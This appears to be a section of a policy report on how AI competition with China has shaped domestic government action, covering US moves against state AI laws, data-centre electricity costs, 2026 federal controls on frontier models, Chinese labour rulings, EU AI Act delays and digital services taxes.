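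There is little sign, then, that Americans direct their worries about AI mainly at China. Many would rather restrain AI at home, though that doesn't necessarily mean they are angry with the companies that make it. But few Americans have lost a job to AI so far, and opinions could change. Anelli and colleagues studied more than twenty years of elections, and observers in the first years might not have predicted which parties would eventually gain votes because of robots. A politician could still persuade displaced office workers that foreigners are to blame.

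### From attitudes to war

The kind of nationalism that grew with robot adoption in Europe had little to do with war. Anelli and colleagues scored each party's nationalism by the claims in its manifesto. They counted support for the national way of life, traditional morality, and law and order as nationalist, along with opposition to multiculturalism. They did not count promises to confront a rival power. The protectionist right gained the most, and they identified this group partly by its isolationism. An isolationist government may stay out of foreign wars, but it may also abandon allies that its support was protecting.

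People can also express opinions about China without giving anything up. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok. If people won't give up a free Chinese app, it is hard to tell from polls how much they would sacrifice in a conflict with China.

Public opinion could still push a government into a race, as Dafoe thought it had after Sputnik. A public that is mistaken about who is ahead may support measures it would otherwise think unnecessary. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent were not sure, although the best American models are several months ahead. In 2018, too, Americans rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own, and Zhang and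 Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could make tensions worse.

To test whether unrest leads to conflict, researchers would have to compare how governments acted abroad when automation had hurt many of their voters and when it had hurt few. This is much harder than studying elections, because there are only a few great powers to compare, whereas election studies can use hundreds of European regions. Trump's first term is the closest to a complete example. If Frey and colleagues are right that robots helped him win in 2016, automation contributed to the trade war he started with China two years later. But Trump hardly mentioned technology in his campaign, and he had been complaining about foreign trade since the 1980s. The confrontation was also over tariffs, far short of the military conflict that CNAS feared.

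## What governments have done at home in the name of competition

Governments have cited competition over AI as a reason both to loosen and to tighten control of the technology. The Trump administration invoked China when it tried to stop American states from regulating AI, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on national security grounds. Chinese officials have limited employers' freedom to dismiss workers whom AI replaces, while the European Union has delayed rules on using AI in hiring. American pressure has also weakened international efforts to tax large technology companies.

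### The campaign against state AI laws

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wanted federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. They also wanted a review of consumer-protection investigations begun under President Biden, in case they held AI companies liable in ways that discouraged innovation.

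The plan describes its agenda as "worker-first" and predicts that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. Its measures for workers are mostly training and research. Employers could pay for AI courses tax-free, and a new hub in the Labor Department would study job losses and wages. Economists disagree a lot about AI's effects, so better data would be useful, but the plan offers no new income support to people who lose their jobs.

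In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a temporary ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, and a second attempt in Congress to override those laws failed later that year. Trump then turned to an executive order. Without a single federal standard, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

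On 11 December he signed the order published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which uses several methods.

| Method | How it puts pressure on states |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court |
| Broadband funds | States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to part of the remaining federal money |
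| Other grants | Agencies consider requiring states not to pass or enforce such laws |
| Disclosure rules | The communications regulator considers a national standard that would override state ones |
| Consumer law | The trade regulator explains when federal law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers |

The order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law overriding state ones, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's use of AI. These exemptions do not include laws protecting workers, though his advisers could add others.

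Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that the order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order's main effect may be on legislators who fear losing federal money or having to defend a law in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described one group's opposition to every federal attempt to override state laws since the December order.

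### Data centres and electricity bills

On the day Trump released the Action Plan, he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. The plan used the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" for infrastructure and rejected "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle. Many states also compete for data centres, and more than 30 exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. This is close to the race to the bottom that Dafoe described, except that the competitors are American states, and the company they attract might have built in the United States anyway.

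Households can end up paying for the extra electricity. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American power grid, attributed to data centres about $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving generating capacity for 2025–26. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people the grid serves, though businesses pay part of it. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on electricity than rich ones, so higher bills increase inequality even if AI displaces no workers.

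In March 2026 Trump had the largest AI companies sign a pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. State regulators still decide how to divide most of the cost of the grid among customers, so the pledge's effect depends largely on them. The administration promised that companies would pay, rather than telling voters to accept higher bills for the sake of beating China. This suggests that the competition argument has limits when voters can see the costs.

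### Control over new models

The same administration began to restrict AI itself in 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos. The White House intervened in the model's release without specific legal power to do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing would have damaged its already poor relations with the government. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

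Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May creating a voluntary review process for new models. He cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", while another source said that he "just hates regulation".

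The draft had allowed for a 90-day review before release. In December 2026 the best American models led the best Chinese open-weight model by about that long, so such a delay could have erased most of American customers' advantage. The country would have lost much less, because the developer and the government could have kept using the model during the review.

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a secret test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

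On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method used to find only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it did not object to government control in principle, and it supported a law that would let officials block unsafe models through a transparent process.

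The legal basis for the controls was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials relied partly on rules meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. They applied these rules to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. They also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

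The government relaxed the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June it let selected partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. It received approval for a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that companies can hardly see the process as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

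This is good evidence that security concerns can bring tighter control. The shutdown was much stricter than the review Trump had called off three weeks earlier for fear of losing the lead over China. The shutdown also fits Dafoe's expectation that security would come to dominate economic considerations once AI had strategic value. RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones, the same argument the administration had used against regulation.

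But the new controls do little for workers because they concern hacking. A model that could replace a million clerks but not break into a computer would not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies can decline to take part and that the order does not define the models it covers. The administration completed the details in August but did not publish them. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

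The June shutdown also matters for inequality between countries. Foreign companies that had built their work on Fable lost access to it overnight, for a reason unrelated to them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that controlled access will exclude some users and fragment the market. Segal warns that politicised dealings with AI companies could make other countries distrust American technology. Some of them would then have more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

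### Chinese dismissals and European delays

China is the clearest example of a government that promotes AI quickly while protecting some workers from it. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets of more than 70 percent use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council also told officials to assess the risks to employment and to direct innovation towards fields that could create many jobs, but these instructions are vague compared with the adoption targets.

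Labour law gives workers more definite protection. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had dismissed him after automating his job. Chinese law lets a company end a contract that a major change in circumstances has made impossible to carry out. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's business choice and did not count as such a change, so the dismissal was illegal. The company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or find him another suitable job.

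Such a ruling makes automation more expensive but does not prevent it. An employer usually owes one month's pay for each year of service if a dismissal is lawful, and twice as much if it is illegal. For a worker with ten years' service, the penalty is ten extra months' pay. If AI does the job for 30 percent of the wage, the company recovers the penalty in about 14 months. The worker can also ask for the job back, which would delay the saving.

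The ruling protects people who already have jobs but does not help young people looking for their first one, who seem to have suffered most from AI so far. It could even hurt them, because an employer that cannot easily dismiss staff later has a reason to hire fewer now. Publicised cases also guide Chinese arbitrators without binding them, and workers benefit only if they bring a claim.

The European Union passed broad protections, then began to worry that they would hold back its companies. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is used to screen job applicants, monitor employees or decide on dismissals. Companies must test such systems and have people oversee them, and employers must tell workers about them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a programme to simplify digital law and make Europe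 more competitive. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027.

This delay affects workers more directly than anything in the American framework for reviewing models. If a faulty program rejects someone for a job in 2027, she will lack protections that she would have had under the original timetable. The Union delayed the rules partly for competitiveness and partly because the organisations writing the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what to do. It also kept the rules, and a 16-month delay harms workers much less than repeal would.

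### Taxes on technology companies

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. If a company paid less in one country, others could collect the difference, so countries would gain less by undercutting each other. Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American companies.

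The threat led the other members of the G7 to agree in June 2025 to exempt American multinationals from the parts of the system that let one country tax profits a company earned in another. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax, and in January 2026 more than 140 countries accepted the exemption. Each country can still apply the minimum to profits that American companies report there. Countries have more freedom to attract those profits with lower rates because other governments can no longer collect the difference, although the United States has minimum taxes of its own.

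Governments have had mixed success with digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue large technology companies earn from local users. India abolished its tax on online advertising in April 2025. Canada was about to collect its 3 percent tax for the first time that June when Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the government cancelled it within days. Canada's budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. Britain kept its 2 percent tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

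Like Rajan's proposed tax on the use of AI, these taxes are hard to avoid by moving. But they can be heavy. A 3 percent tax on revenue takes 15 percent of the profit of a company with a 20 percent profit margin, and most of the companies large enough to pay are American. A tax on AI use could meet the same opposition from Washington, so even a tax that is hard to avoid by moving may bring the threat of tariffs.

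In the race to the bottom that Dafoe feared, governments cut taxes because companies might leave. Canada's tax would have applied to American companies even if they had no staff there, but Canada dropped it under threat from a foreign government. Both pressures reduce public revenue, but they require different remedies. Countries can respond to mobile companies by taxing customers or sales. To resist threats, they need bargaining power, which small countries can best gain by acting together.

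Proposals to share the gains from AI have made little progress in the European Parliament or the US Congress. In 2017 the European Parliament called for laws on robots but rejected a tax on them to support or retrain displaced workers. The robotics industry had warned that such a tax would harm competitiveness and jobs. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly published a policy outline in 2025 proposing that AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, but it was not a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that year, but it would only require employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

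### Whether rivalry is the real reason

The American record suggests that competition with China often served as an argument for policies the Trump administration already wanted. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and he revoked it on his first day in office, before DeepSeek's model caused alarm in Washington. The Action Plan also calls for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidance on AI risks, a change with no obvious connection to competition with China. In December 2025, Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, citing the risk that China might catch up, but that same month he announced that Nvidia could sell a powerful chip to China.

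Industry also had reasons to favour the argument. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) records business groups' praise for the plan, and R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed deregulation as a way to win the race. Such support may still be sincere, since a company can believe that the rules which reduce its profits would also weaken its country.

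However, the policy did not wholly favour AI companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and by June was struggling with the new controls. Trump's coalition was also divided. More than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to make testing compulsory, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted the voluntary order signed.

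Talk of China did not persuade everyone either. In 2025, nearly every senator voted against the ban on state AI laws, which the White House supported. The vote came six months after DeepSeek's success, when fear of China was an especially useful argument. American politicians therefore still had a choice despite the rivalry.

The foreign cases better support the idea that competition limits protection. European legislators had approved the rules on AI in hiring before they delayed them, and Canada's government had defended its digital tax for years. Both backed down after the economic costs became more pressing. But Canada yielded to its closest ally in a trade dispute, and it was not trying to keep up with China. American trade policy may therefore do more than the AI race to limit the freedom of governments outside the two leading powers to tax technology companies.

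China's case further weakens the general claim. Its government has at least as much reason as the American one to fear falling behind, yet its labour authorities publicised a ruling that makes replacing workers more expensive. A likely reason is the government's fear of unrest. Rivalry may limit how much protection a government will accept, but these cases suggest that how close it goes to that limit depends on how much it fears voters, protesters or companies.

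### Managing disruption as a source of strength

In 2018 CNAS said that any successful American AI strategy would have to cover options for displaced workers. It also expected education to become a national security issue, because a country's supply of skilled people could determine how well it used AI. By this reasoning, helping workers is part of the competition, and a government that cuts this help to move faster may weaken the country.

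The Action Plan partly makes the same argument. It says that slow adoption by large organisations holds AI back more than a shortage of good models does, and it lists distrust as one cause of the slow adoption. A nurse who expects her employer to retrain her has less reason to resist a new program than one who expects to lose her job. If a country's power comes from using AI throughout its economy, as Ding argues, reducing that resistance could add more to its power than a slightly better model would.

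Unlike retraining or income support, a strict rule against dismissals may keep people in jobs that AI does better. The rule could still help adoption if it made workers secure enough to cooperate with new technology, but it would hinder adoption if employers responded by leaving their methods unchanged.

A government can shorten a safety review immediately and point to a model released two months sooner, but retraining workers takes years, and a later government may get the credit. Leaders who judge the competition by who is three months ahead will see little reason to pay for retraining, even if it would make their country stronger in ten years.
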